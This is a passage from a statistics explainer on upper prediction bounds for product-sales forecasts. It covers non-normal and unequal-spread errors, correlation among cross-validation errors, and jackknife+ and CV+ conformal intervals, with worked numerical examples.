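and choose non-negative values of $\omega$ and $\beta$ that best match the squared past errors. If $\beta$ is zero, the margin is the same for every forecast. In their simulations this helped selectively, with larger improvements in service where the spread depended more strongly on the forecast.

The spread of the errors may depend on a variable other than the forecast. For forecasts of electricity demand, wind and solar power, *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) selects the variable most strongly related to the errors and estimates a separate error distribution for each of its values. It considers only variables with a physical or operational link to the errors, because others may be related to them only by chance.

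*From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) tests how the shape of the errors and their changing spread affect forecasts of electricity demand in Germany, Poland and New England. It scores forecasts of the 99 percentiles of demand with a penalty, so lower is better. In Germany, with the paper's improved point forecasts as input, replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution or a more flexible skewed one changed the penalty by less than 0.3%. Letting the spread vary with the predictors cut the penalty for the 20 most extreme percentiles by 2.4% in Germany, about 5% in New England and under 1% in Poland. Correcting the point forecast mattered far more. In New England, the grid operator's own forecasts were so biased that adding predictors to correct them cut the overall penalty by 29%, with a normal distribution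 of constant spread in both cases. A forecaster with limited time should probably fix bias first, then unequal spread, and then the shape.

### Checking the held-out errors

Chatfield advises forecasters to check that errors are at least approximately normal before using normal multipliers, and singles out asymmetry and heavy tails as the main departures to look for. Two plots of the held-out errors are a good start:

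- A Q–Q plot sets the sorted errors against the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal errors lie close to a straight line. For an upper bound, the right-hand end matters most, and points that rise above the line there mean that large positive errors are bigger than the normal formula allows.
- A plot of the errors against the forecasts, or against an important predictor, shows unequal spread as a band that widens or narrows. It is worth looking at this plot first, since unequal spread can make the Q–Q plot look heavy-tailed.

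Formal tests exist for both problems, but they are weak when errors are few. In samples of 20 normal errors, the calculated skewness, which is zero for a perfectly symmetric sample, has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so only values above about 1 or below about -1 would be hard to attribute to chance. Passing a test on 20 errors is therefore very little evidence of normality. With many thousands of errors, a test will reject normality because of departures too small to affect the bound.

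A more direct check is to count how many held-out outcomes fall outside their prediction intervals. In *Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method*, Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier (2021) do this for Gaussian processes, which produce their own normal intervals. They leave out each observation in turn, find the share that fall inside their intervals, and adjust the model until that share matches the nominal level. They make the adjustment as small as possible, which keeps the intervals from becoming needlessly wide.

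Counting also needs a lot of data. With 100 independent errors and a correct 95% bound, about five outcomes exceed the bound on average, and ten or more do so about 3% of the time. If the manufacturer treats ten or more as a warning, but its errors are exponential and the true coverage is 92.9%, it will get that warning only about 17% of the time. With 1,000 errors and a similar rule, it would detect the problem about 85% of the time. A 99% bound is even harder to check, because only one in 100 errors should exceed it on average.

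With few errors, a forecaster has to rely partly on assumptions. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) describes the choice between keeping and ignoring the signs of past errors when building intervals directly from them. Ignoring the signs makes the estimates steadier in small samples but assumes that the errors are symmetric around zero. Knowledge of the subject can help with this choice when the goal is an upper bound on product sales. Sales cannot fall below zero but have no fixed ceiling, so a longer upper tail is plausible even if 20 errors do not show it.

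### Forecasting on a log scale

Transforming the data makes some forecast errors close to normal. According to Chatfield, this is especially likely for annual economic figures that cannot be negative and grow steadily, where percentage changes matter more than absolute ones. For such figures, errors from a model of the raw data are typically skewed to the right. Williams and Goodman also found skewed errors in their telephone data, closer to a gamma distribution than to a normal one.

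The usual remedy is to forecast the logarithm of the outcome. The forecaster cross-validates the model on the logs, calculates the mean $\bar e$ and standard deviation $s$ of the held-out errors in logs, and converts the bound back:

$$U = \exp\left(\hat g + \bar e + 1.645\,s\right),$$

where $\hat g$ is the forecast of the log. The converted bound keeps its coverage, because an outcome is below $U$ exactly when its log is below $\log U$. On the original scale, the bound is now a multiple of the forecast instead of a fixed distance above it.

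Suppose $\bar e$ is zero, $s$ is 0.3 and the converted forecast $\exp(\hat g)$ is 100 units. The upper 95% bound is $100 \times e^{0.49} = 164$ units and the matching lower bound is 61, so the range extends further above the forecast than below it. For a forecast of 500 units, the upper bound would be 819. If the logs are normal, a 95% normal bound calculated on the original scale would be 157 for the 100-unit forecast and would cover 93.5% of outcomes. At 99%, the normal bound would be 179 instead of the correct 201 and would cover 97.4%.

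Chatfield points out that an unbiased forecast of the log becomes biased when converted back. In this example, 100 units is the median of the possible outcomes, but their mean is $100 \times e^{0.3^2/2} = 104.6$. A manufacturer that wants to forecast average sales should use 104.6 but leave the bound at 164, because multiplying the bound by the same correction would raise it to 171 and its coverage to 96.4%.

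Logs work best when the typical error is proportional to the size of the outcome. If errors for large launches are only slightly bigger in absolute terms than errors for small ones, a log model will set the bounds too high for large launches and too low for small ones. The log of zero is undefined, so logs can't be used for products that sometimes sell nothing. A forecaster can also use logs for only some of the quantities in a set of forecasts. Kaack and colleagues used log errors for energy prices, which tend to be skewed, and ordinary percentage errors for everything else. A forecaster who switches to logs should repeat the plots on the new errors, because the 1.645 now depends on the log errors being normal.

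## Why held-out errors are not independent

Held-out errors are correlated even when the launches are unrelated, because each launch helps to fit the models that predict the others. The t multipliers and the usual standard error both treat the errors as independent. The correlation between any two errors is usually tiny. It hardly affects a bound on the next launch's sales, but it can badly distort a bound on the model's average error. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) give the classic analysis in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*.

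### How training data links the errors

Suppose one of the manufacturer's 100 launches sold far more than expected from its price and advertising, purely by luck. With ten folds, that launch is in the training data of nine fold models, and it raises all nine models' forecasts for similar launches. The errors on those launches therefore move down together. Errors within the same fold are even more closely related, because one model predicts all ten launches and any flaw in it affects all ten errors.

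Two launches in different folds are also linked directly, because each helps train the model that predicts the other. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that the errors therefore remain correlated even with two folds, when the two training sets share no observations.

We can calculate these effects for a very simple forecaster, which predicts every launch with the average sales of the training launches. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of sales. Two errors in the same fold use the same forecast, the average sales of 90 launches, so their covariance is $\sigma^2/90$. For two errors in different folds, the forecasts share 80 of their 90 launches, which contributes $80\sigma^2/90^2$. But each launch's sales are also part of the other launch's forecast, which is subtracted when calculating the error, and this contributes $-2\sigma^2/90$. The total is about $-0.012\sigma^2$.

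In this case the negative covariances cancel the other terms in the variance of the mean error, and the mean of the 100 held-out errors is exactly zero for any data set. Assuming independence would give that mean a standard error of about $\sigma/10$, when its true standard error is zero.

That example uses signed errors. For a measure of accuracy such as squared error, Bates and colleagues expect the covariances to be positive in most cases. The average then varies more from sample to sample than it would if the errors were independent, so the usual standard error is too small.

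### The variance of the average error

From here on, let $e_i$ be any measure of the error on observation $i$, such as its squared error. There are 4,950 pairs of errors among 100 launches, but if the order of the observations has no effect on the fitted model, symmetry reduces the problem to three numbers:

- $a_1$, the variance of a single error;
- $a_2$, the covariance between two errors in the same fold;
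- $a_3$, the covariance between two errors in different folds.

Each error has $n/k - 1$ partners in its own fold and $n - n/k$ in other folds, so the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{a_1}{n} + \frac{n/k - 1}{n}\,a_2 + \frac{n - n/k}{n}\,a_3.$$

The usual standard error keeps only the first term, $a_1/n$. Suppose $n = 100$, $k = 10$, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = a_3 = 0.01$, so that any two errors have a correlation of 1%. The three terms are then 0.0100, 0.0009 and 0.0090, so the variance of the average is 0.0199, roughly double what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated.

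The spread of the single errors barely changes. The expected value of $s^2$ is 0.99 ($a_1$ minus the average covariance), so $s$ falls by about 0.5%. The table shows the effect on upper bounds if the errors are normal.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 0.0100 | 0.0199 |
| Expected value of $s^2$ | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Coverage of a "95%" bound on the expected error | 95% | 88% |
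| Coverage of a "95%" bound on the next error | 95% | 94.8% to 95% |

The range in the last row depends on how the next error relates to the past ones. If it has the same 1% correlation with each of them, the t formula is still exact, because the component all the errors share cancels out of both $e_{n+1} - \bar e$ and $s$. If the next error is independent of the past ones, coverage is 94.8%. A manufacturer setting a stock level can ignore either discrepancy, because the shape of the errors and their unequal spread matter far more.

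Correlations between errors can remain a problem for the average even with more data. They shrink as the sample grows, because one launch among 1,000 has little effect on a model. But each error then covaries with 999 others instead of 99, so the sum of its covariances can stay as large as before.

The usual estimate of the variance can be too small by more than a factor of two. Bates and colleagues simulate a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, only four of which matter, and find that the estimate is too small by a factor of about 2.65. By the formula above, an average correlation between errors of less than 0.02 is enough to cause this.

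### Why one run cannot measure the dependence

Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator based on the errors from one run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every population. This includes any estimator that puts estimates of $a_2$ and $a_3$ from those errors into the formula.

They first show that an unbiased estimator could only involve squares of errors and products of pairs. By symmetry, the expected value of any such estimator has the form

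$$c_1(a_1 + \mu^2) + c_2(a_2 + \mu^2) + c_3(a_3 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected error and the forecaster is free to choose $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The $\mu^2$ appears because the expected product of two errors is their covariance plus the square of their mean. To match the variance formula, the weights must be

$$c_1 = \frac1n, \qquad c_2 = \frac{n/k-1}{n}, \qquad c_3 = \frac{n-n/k}{n}.$$

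These add up to 1. But the unknown $\mu^2$ drops out only if they add up to 0, so no choice works.

If all 100 squared errors are high, the model might be inaccurate on average, or its expected error might be lower and this particular dataset might have raised all the errors together. One run yields one value of $\bar e$, and a single draw is not enough to estimate a variance. Repeating the procedure with new folds doesn't help, because every repetition uses the same 100 launches.

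The theorem doesn't rule out estimators that are slightly biased, or that are unbiased under extra assumptions. For example, if each fold had separate training data, $a_3$ would be zero and an unbiased estimator would exist. Without such assumptions, the bias has no useful limit. Bengio and Grandvalet show that symmetry alone allows $a_2$ to be anywhere between zero and $a_1$, and $a_3$ anywhere from slightly below zero up to $a_1$.

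Their experiments used least-squares regression with 30 predictors and ten folds. In small samples, the covariance between folds contributed a large part of the variance of the average squared error. It hardly mattered in large samples of well-behaved data, because the fold models were nearly the same. They then drew the predictors and noise for 5% of the observations with ten times the usual standard deviation. The covariance between folds now contributed about as much as $a_1$, even with 20 observations per coefficient. Sales data with a few extreme launches may well be closer to this case with outliers.

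### A correction for overlapping samples

A popular adjustment comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who wanted a standard error that allows for the choice of training set. Let $v$ be the sample variance of $k$ scores. If the scores were independent, the estimated variance of their average would be $v/k$. The correction replaces $1/k$ with

$$\frac1k + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

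The extra term comes from a guess about correlation. If every pair of scores has the same positive correlation $\rho$, their average varies more than it would if they were independent, and their sample variance is on average only $1-\rho$ times the true variance. To correct for both, the sample variance is multiplied by $1/k + \rho/(1-\rho)$ to estimate the variance of the average. Nadeau and Bengio guess that $\rho$ equals the fraction of the data used for testing, which makes $\rho/(1-\rho)$ the ratio of test to training data.

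With five folds, $1/k$ is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.25, so the variance rises by a factor of 2.25 and the standard error by a factor of 1.5. In the manufacturer's five-fold example, the standard error of the average RMSE rises from 0.63 to 0.95 units, and the upper confidence bound on the expected score rises from 9.2 to 9.9. With ten folds, the standard error would rise by a factor of 1.45.

However, the correction was derived for repeated random splits, in which each test set is a new random draw from the same data, so the test sets overlap. If each contains 20% of the launches, on average 20% of the launches in one are also in another, and that alone gives their scores a correlation of 0.2. The folds in k-fold cross-validation never overlap, so their scores are correlated only through training, and that correlation need not be 0.2. If it is close to zero, the correction makes the interval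 about 1.5 times too wide.

According to *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026), the correction can be too large or too small even for random splits. It is exact in large samples when the model minimizes the same error measure used in cross-validation, because training then adds almost no correlation, leaving only the effect of the overlap. For k-fold, the correction is best treated as a rule of thumb that is safer than assuming independence.

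Bates and colleagues describe another proposal by Nadeau and Bengio, which is to split the data in half and cross-validate within each half. This method typically gives standard errors that are much too large, because each model is trained on less than half of the data.

### Central limit theorems for cross-validation

Two papers from 2020 prove that the average cross-validation error is approximately normal in large samples of independent observations if the fitting procedure is stable, meaning that replacing a few training observations barely changes its predictions. The papers differ in which error they target and how much stability they require.

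*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* targets the average expected error of the $k$ fold models produced in the run. This target changes with the dataset because different datasets produce different models.

The stability condition concerns the difference between a model's loss on a new case and that model's expected loss. When one training observation is replaced with a fresh one and the model is refit, the average squared change in this difference must shrink faster than $1/n$ (when the variance of the loss does not vanish). Subtracting the expected loss makes the condition easier to meet. If the new observation makes the model worse everywhere, the loss and the expected loss both rise, and the two increases cancel.

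Under this condition, the usual standard error $s/\sqrt n$ is correct in large samples, despite the dependence. Many procedures meet it, including some nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and stochastic gradient descent. For a fixed number of folds, such as ten, a weaker condition is enough. The paper also compares its intervals with ones that are valid at every finite sample size but rely on conservative inequalities. In a regression experiment, the narrowest of those was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from the central limit theorem.

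Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, prove a similar result for the fold models and then turn to a harder target, the expected error over all datasets that the population might have produced. This target is a fixed number. Reaching it requires more stability:

- Replacing one training observation must change the loss on a new case by less than the order of $1/\sqrt n$.
- Replacing a second observation must alter that change by less than the order of $1/n$.
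- Averaged over new cases, the first change must be no larger than the order of $1/n$, and the alteration must be smaller than the order of $n^{-3/2}$.

The variance now has to account for the random draw of the training data. Austern and Zhou's formula sums the variance of the loss for a given model, the variability of the fitted models' expected error, and twice a covariance between the two. The covariance can be negative, so an interval for the fixed target may be wider or narrower than one for the fold models. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves a theorem for the fixed target without the condition on replacing a second observation.

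These results apply to large samples. Bates and colleagues caution that stability may fail when there are many predictors or few observations, and that it is unclear what the theorems imply for cases like their simulation with 90 observations. A forecaster has good reason to rely on the theorems with 10 predictors and 10,000 past launches, but not with 50 predictors and 100 launches.

### An exact identity and the number of folds

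O'Connell and Speiser derive a formula for the variance that is exact at every sample size. They start from the fact that each observation plays two roles, once when cross-validation tests a model on it and again when it trains the other models. An observation's validation influence is its expected loss when held out, averaged over possible training sets. Its training influence is its effect on the fitted model's expected loss, multiplied by the size of the training set. Write $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ for the variances of these two influences and $\gamma$ for their covariance. For k-fold cross-validation,

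$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma}{n} + \text{terms for the joint effects of two or more observations}.$$

For stable models, the joint effects are small in large samples, and the remaining terms match those in Austern and Zhou's variance one by one. The usual standard error accounts for only $\sigma_V^2$.

A forecaster that predicts the training average provides a check. A launch that sells one unit above the mean raises its own signed error by one unit and lowers the signed errors of the launches it helps predict by a total of one unit. Both influences have variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance is $-\sigma^2$, so the numerator is zero, as it should be because the average signed error never varies.

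Omitting $\sigma_T^2$ and $\gamma$ matters little in large samples if the model minimizes a smooth loss and cross-validation reports that same loss. Both terms then vanish, because at the minimum a small change in the coefficients makes no first-order difference to the expected loss. This is true of least squares judged by squared error. It is generally not true of a model fitted to the logarithm of sales but judged by squared error in units, or of a classifier fitted by one measure and judged by another. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, which used a simple smoothing method to predict a yes-or-no outcome, the missing terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance, so a standard error without them would be about a quarter too small.

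The full identity was checked on three error measures, several ways of splitting the data, and samples of 250 to 1,000. When the prediction included the joint effects of pairs, the variance measured over 100,000 simulated datasets was between 0.99 and 1.06 times the predicted value in every case. Without those effects, the prediction was off by as much as 23%.

The main part of the formula does not contain $k$. This contradicts a common argument that using many folds increases the variance because the training sets overlap more. Greater overlap does make some pairs of errors more alike, but each observation's total weight in training is $1/n$ for any number of folds.

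The number of folds enters through the smaller terms, and the training-average forecaster shows how small they can be. If outcomes are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, splitting the squared errors into variation within and between folds gives the exact variance of the cross-validated mean squared error:

$$\frac{2\sigma^4}{n^2}\left(n - k + \frac{k^4}{(k-1)^3}\right).$$

With 100 observations, the standard error is $0.151\sigma^2$ for two folds, $0.145\sigma^2$ for five, and $0.144\sigma^2$ for both ten folds and leave-one-out, so using more than five folds adds little precision.

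O'Connell and Speiser prove that, to this level of approximation, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme as long as the main part of the variance does not grow when models train on more data. Under one further condition, a forecaster who has the compute for 50 model fits should run 50 folds once instead of ten folds five times. Repetition removes only the noise from random assignment to folds, which for k-fold is already small. The spread among repeated runs measures only that noise, so it is far too small to serve as a standard error.

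The conditions can fail, and Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) conclude in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that no number of folds is best for every problem. They study the mean squared difference between the cross-validation estimate and the error of the model being evaluated, for the worst possible population. They prove that this difference is at least of order $\sqrt k/n$ for any procedure that picks the model with the lowest error on its sample, compared with $1/n$ for a test on $n$ fresh cases.

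Nachum and colleagues give the example of a rule that ignores all predictors and always predicts the more common label. Suppose 50 past launches succeeded and 50 failed. When a success is left out, failures outnumber successes 50 to 49, so the rule predicts failure, and when a failure is left out, it predicts success. The leave-one-out error rate is therefore 100%, although the rule would be wrong about half the time on new launches. They show that with three folds, the worst-case error of the estimate is of the optimal order, $1/n$.

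A regression forecast of unit sales does not flip like this when one launch is removed, so the identity is probably the better guide for such forecasts. A procedure that first chooses between two closely matched models might flip, so five or ten folds are safer for it than leave-one-out.

### Whose error does cross-validation estimate?

The manufacturer plans to use the model refitted to all 100 launches. But for least squares, the independence theorem of Bates and colleagues implies that the cross-validation estimate carries no information about that particular model's error once the predictor values are known.

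The proof relies on a property called linear invariance. Adding any linear combination of the predictors to the outcomes shifts every fold model's predictions by exactly the same amount, so the held-out errors don't change. The cross-validation estimate therefore depends on the outcomes only through the residuals.

They restate the result using a hypothetical second company that made 100 launches with exactly the same prices and advertising budgets, in the same market, but with different luck. Cross-validating the second company's sales would be just as informative for judging the first company's fitted model as cross-validating the first company's own sales. The theorem also covers bootstrap estimates, Mallows's $C_p$ (which adds a penalty to the error on the fitting data), and a single split into training and test data when the forecaster then refits the model to all the data.

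The size of the problem depends on the number of predictors. If that number is fixed as the sample grows, the fitted model's error and the average error over datasets become too close for the distinction to matter. Bates and colleagues therefore study the case where the numbers of predictors and observations grow in proportion. In that case, the outcomes contribute variance of order $1/n$ to the model's true error, while the predictor values contribute only about $1/n^2$. The correlation between the true error and the cross-validation estimate goes to zero.

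In the launch example with normal predictors, these differences can be calculated. With 50 predictors, the expected squared error averages 808 over possible datasets, with a standard deviation of about 118. Variation in the predictor values alone would give a standard deviation of only 17. The typical error of a refitted model would therefore usually be between 26 and 30 units. With 10 predictors, the range is only 20.6 to 21.6.

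A confidence interval for the error of the fitted model must include this extra variation, so it is wider than one for the average error over datasets. Nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside each training set, is meant to produce this wider interval.

The consequences are mild for a bound on the next launch. Suppose the manufacturer with 50 predictors knew the average error over datasets, 28.4 units, and used it to set a 95% bound. The bound would cover about 94% of launches if its own model's typical error were 30 units, and about 96% if that error were 26 units.

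## Coverage guarantees without normal errors

A forecaster can avoid assuming normal errors by taking the margin directly from the held-out errors. The forecaster sorts the errors and adds one from near the top of the list to the forecast, instead of adding 1.645 standard deviations. Some versions of this method guarantee a minimum coverage whatever the distribution of the errors, but the most obvious version does not.

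### An upper bound from sorted errors

Write $1-\alpha$ for the nominal level, so that $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95% bound. The steps are:

1. Collect the $n$ held-out errors $e_i$ and keep their signs.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate $r = (1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and round it up to a whole number.
4. Add the $r$-th smallest error to the refitted model's forecast.

With 100 launches, $r$ is 96, so the bound is the forecast plus the fifth-largest error. The signed errors already include any bias, so the forecaster need not add $\bar e$. For a two-sided interval, the forecaster can sort the absolute errors and extend the interval by the $r$-th smallest on each side of the forecast, or set the two ends separately if the errors are skewed.

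The $n+1$ comes from ranking the next error together with the $n$ past ones. If the next error is exchangeable with the past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in this ranking. It therefore falls at or below the $r$-th smallest past error with probability at least $r/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution of the errors.

The same argument limits the coverage level that a few errors can guarantee. The largest of $n$ past errors gives the highest finite bound, with a guaranteed level of $n/(n+1)$, which is 83% with five errors, 91% with ten and 95% with 19. With fewer than 19 errors, step 3 requires an error beyond the end of the list, so the 95% bound is infinite. A 99% bound needs at least 99 errors. Student's t gives a finite 95% bound from five errors only because it assumes that the unobserved part of the tail is normal.

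Dropping the normal assumption also makes the bound vary more between samples. The manufacturer has 100 errors with a standard deviation of 7.98 units. If the errors were normal, the 95% bound would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 units when computed from sorted errors and about 1.2 units when computed with the normal formula. But the sorted-error bound's coverage averages 95% for skewed errors too, while the normal formula gives 92.9% for the exponential errors considered above.

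Barber, Candès and colleagues (*Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, 2020) trace leave-one-out methods for assessing or calibrating predictions to Stone in 1974, Geisser in 1975, and Butler and Rothman in 1980. These methods generally worked well in practice, but until recently there was little theory about their coverage.

### Why the refitted model has no guarantee

The rank argument requires the next error to be exchangeable with the past ones. But the next error comes from the refitted model, which is trained on more data than the fold models. The earlier example with odd and even numbers of observations showed that this mismatch can reduce coverage to zero.

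Barber and colleagues give another example, in which more data makes the model's predictions worse. Every outcome is 0. A model fitted to $n$ observations predicts 0 at any predictor value it has already seen and $n$ everywhere else. With 100 observations, each leave-one-out model is fitted to 99, so it predicts 99 for the observation left out and is wrong by 99. The model fitted to all 100 predicts 100 for the next case, so the interval is $100 \pm 99$, or 1 to 199, which never contains the outcome. If the model predicts $-n$ instead, the upper bound is $-100 + 99 = -1$, which is below every outcome.

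Such examples are unrealistic, but they rule out any coverage guarantee for the ordinary interval that holds for all fitting procedures.

### CV+

The remedy is to pair each held-out error with a forecast from the same model. The forecaster keeps the fold models after cross-validation and uses all of them to predict the new launch:

1. For each past launch $i$, take the fold model $\hat f^{(-j(i))}$ that did not train on it, where $j(i)$ is the launch's fold.
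2. Use that model to forecast the new launch, and add the launch's held-out error:

$$U_i = \hat f^{(-j(i))}(x_{\text{new}}) + e_i.$$

3. Sort the $n$ values of $U_i$ and take the $r$-th smallest as the upper bound, with $r$ as before.

To get the upper end of a two-sided interval, the forecaster replaces $e_i$ with $|e_i|$. The lower end is the $r$-th largest value of $\hat f^{(-j(i))}(x_{\text{new}}) - |e_i|$. With one observation per fold, the method is called the jackknife+.

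Suppose the manufacturer's five fold models forecast 96, 99, 100, 102 and 103 units for the new launch. A past launch with an error of +10 contributes 106 if it was in the first fold and 113 if it was in the last. Disagreement between the models therefore widens the interval. The five forecasts have a standard deviation of 2.4 units, which raises the standard deviation of the $U_i$ from 7.98 to about 8.35. With normal errors and a large sample, the 95% bound rises from 113.1 to about 113.7.

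In the example with zero coverage, each leave-one-out model predicts 99 for the new case and has an error of 99. The lower end of the interval is therefore $99 - 99 = 0$, and the interval contains the outcome.

The two-sided interval may not be centred on the refitted model's forecast, and in extreme cases does not contain it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the interval always contains the median of the fold models' forecasts if the folds are the same size and the nominal level is at least 50%. A manufacturer that wants a point forecast inside the interval could use that median, which is 100 in this example.

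### The guarantee and its proof

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for any exchangeable data and any fitting procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the observations. A nominal 95% interval therefore has at least 90% coverage. The same guarantee holds for a one-sided bound with signed errors.

The proof treats the new launch as one of $n+1$ launches. It compares the prediction errors of every pair of launches under a hypothetical model fitted to all the others. If the new launch falls outside the interval, it must have the larger error in at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its comparisons. Any launch that has the larger error in at least that many comparisons is called "strange".

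Only a limited number of launches can be strange. Take 99 past launches and a 95% interval. Each of the 100 launches has 99 comparisons, and a strange one has the larger error in at least 95 of them, so it fails to have the larger error in at most four. Suppose there are $s$ strange launches. They form $s(s-1)/2$ pairs among themselves, and in each pair at least one launch fails to have the larger error. Hence

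$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2} \le 4s,$$

so $s$ is at most 9. By exchangeability, the new launch is no more likely to be strange than any other, so the chance that the interval misses it is at most 9%.

*Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the jackknife+ to comparisons between one treated unit and a few untreated ones, and gives the exact guarantee for small samples. The table shows the results of the paper's formula at a nominal level of 95%.

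| Past observations | Rank used for the upper end | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th (the largest) | 95% |
| 39 | 38th | 92.5% |
| 99 | 95th | 91% |
| 999 | 950th | 90.1% |

The guarantee is strongest with 19 observations because the interval then uses the most extreme values, and only one launch can have the larger error in every comparison.

With $k$ folds, launches in the same fold have no comparison with each other, which weakens the result slightly. Barber and colleagues combine their own argument with an earlier one for small numbers of folds. With $m$ launches in each fold, they get coverage of at least $1-2\alpha-d$, where $d$ is the smaller of

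$$\frac{2(k-1)}{k(m+1)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m-1}{m(k+1)}.$$

For a 95% interval with ten folds, the guarantee is about 82% with 100 launches and 89.8% with 10,000.

Before CV+, Vovk (2012) introduced a related method in *Cross-conformal predictors*. It considers each possible outcome for the new case and keeps those whose errors are not unusually large compared with the held-out errors. Vovk had no theorem about its validity and relied on experiments with one standard dataset. When both methods use absolute errors, the CV+ interval always contains Vovk's prediction set, so the guarantees later proved for his method also apply to CV+. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the two are often identical in practice.

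### Why the factor of two remains

If a single model made all the predictions, the errors would form one ranking, and no more than 5% of launches could be in its top 5%. But the jackknife+ comparisons use a different model for each pair, so they can be circular, with launch A having a larger error than B, B than C, and C than A.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations and a nominal level of 60%. An observation is strange if it has the larger error in at least six comparisons with the others. If the comparisons followed a single ranking, at most four observations could be strange. But seven can be strange if they form a circle in which each has a larger error than the next three and than all three observations outside the circle, because each then has the larger error in six comparisons.

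That shows only that the counting argument cannot do better. Barber and colleagues construct independent data and a fitting procedure for which coverage does fall to about $1-2\alpha$ in large samples. In their example for a 95% interval, about 10% of cases are hard and the model underestimates them, while it predicts the rest perfectly. A new hard case has a larger error than all the easy cases and about half of the hard ones, so it is above about 95% of the $U_i$ and the interval misses it. The construction needs a very unstable procedure, in which removing one observation can reverse the sign of the predictions.

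Coverage in ordinary use is much closer to the nominal level. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the jackknife+ to fast approximations of expensive computer models, describes coverage as usually close to $1-\alpha$. The 90% figure is the worst case for a 95% interval, not an estimate of its coverage.

### Getting back to the nominal level

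The simplest way to guarantee at least 95% coverage is to run the jackknife+ at a nominal level of 97.5%.

Barber and colleagues also propose a "minmax" version, which guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Its upper bound is the highest leave-one-out forecast plus the $r$-th smallest held-out error, and its lower bound is the lowest forecast minus the same error. The proof changes the rule for comparing two launches, counting one as worse only if its smallest error under any of the models exceeds the other launch's error. The strange launch with the lowest such minimum then cannot be worse than any other strange launch. This removes the circularity and limits strange launches to a fraction $\alpha$ of the total.

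The drawback of the minmax method is that its intervals are wide. For the five fold forecasts above, it would start from 103 units and put the bound at about 116.1, compared with 113.7 for CV+. Barber and colleagues consider the method generally too conservative.

Two further methods guarantee $1-\alpha$ coverage. Split conformal prediction fits one model to part of the data and computes its errors on the rest. The same model then makes the forecast, so the rank argument applies exactly. Full conformal prediction uses all the data but refits the model for every possible outcome of the new case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) places CV+ between these two in both computation and efficient use of data. Splitting is a good choice with 10,000 launches and ten predictors, but with 100 launches and 50 predictors, an even split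 would leave only 50 launches to estimate 50 coefficients.

### What stability adds

The ordinary interval around the refitted model also comes close to its nominal level if the model is stable. Barber and colleagues assume that removing one observation changes the prediction for a new case by no more than $\epsilon$, except with probability $\nu$. They prove that the ordinary leave-one-out interval, widened by $\epsilon$ at each end, has coverage of at least

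$$1 - \alpha - 2\sqrt{\nu}.$$

If the outcome's density for given predictor values never exceeds $c$, removing the widening reduces the interval's coverage by at most a further $2\epsilon c$. Some condition like this is necessary because if all outcomes are identical, for example, an interval can miss them by a tiny distance and have zero coverage.

Suppose the manufacturer forecasts each launch from the average sales of the five most similar earlier launches. Removing a launch changes the forecast only if that launch is one of the five, so $\epsilon$ is zero and $\nu$ is $5/n$. For a nominal 95% interval, the guarantee is 90.5% with 10,000 launches and 94.6% with a million. With 100 launches it is only 50%, so the theorem is of little use for small samples, although actual coverage may still be adequate.

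*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* proves that the coverage of Vovk's k-fold method approaches the nominal level as the sample size grows, under two mild assumptions.

However, forecasters often can't tell whether their model is stable enough. Mathematicians have proved stability for nearest-neighbour methods, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and some others, but not for many modern machine-learning methods. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that, in general, it is impossible to certify stability by testing a procedure on data. CV+ therefore has an advantage for complicated models, since its guarantee, though weaker, does not require stability.

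### Coverage for one training set

All these guarantees hold on average over training sets. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) study how often a training set produces intervals with poor coverage.

For CV+ they obtain a useful answer if the folds are large. With $m$ independent observations in each of $k$ folds, the probability of a miss is at most

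$$2\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k/\delta)}{m}}$$

for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. The proof works because, once a fold model is fixed, the errors in its fold are independent. With 10,000 launches, ten folds and a nominal 95% interval, at least nine archives in ten give coverage of 80% or more. The corresponding figure for split conformal prediction with half the launches held out is 93.5%. With only 100 launches in ten folds, the CV+ formula guarantees nothing.

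There is no similar guarantee for the jackknife+, because every launch helps train the models that predict all the others. Bian and Barber construct a procedure for which, in large samples, about a fraction $\alpha$ of training sets give almost no coverage. They also simulate a more realistic case, with 500 observations, a nominal level of 90% and a regression with almost no penalty. With 125, 250 or 1,000 predictors, coverage stayed near 90% from one training set to the next. With 500 predictors, where the regression is highly unstable, coverage was far below 90% for many training sets.

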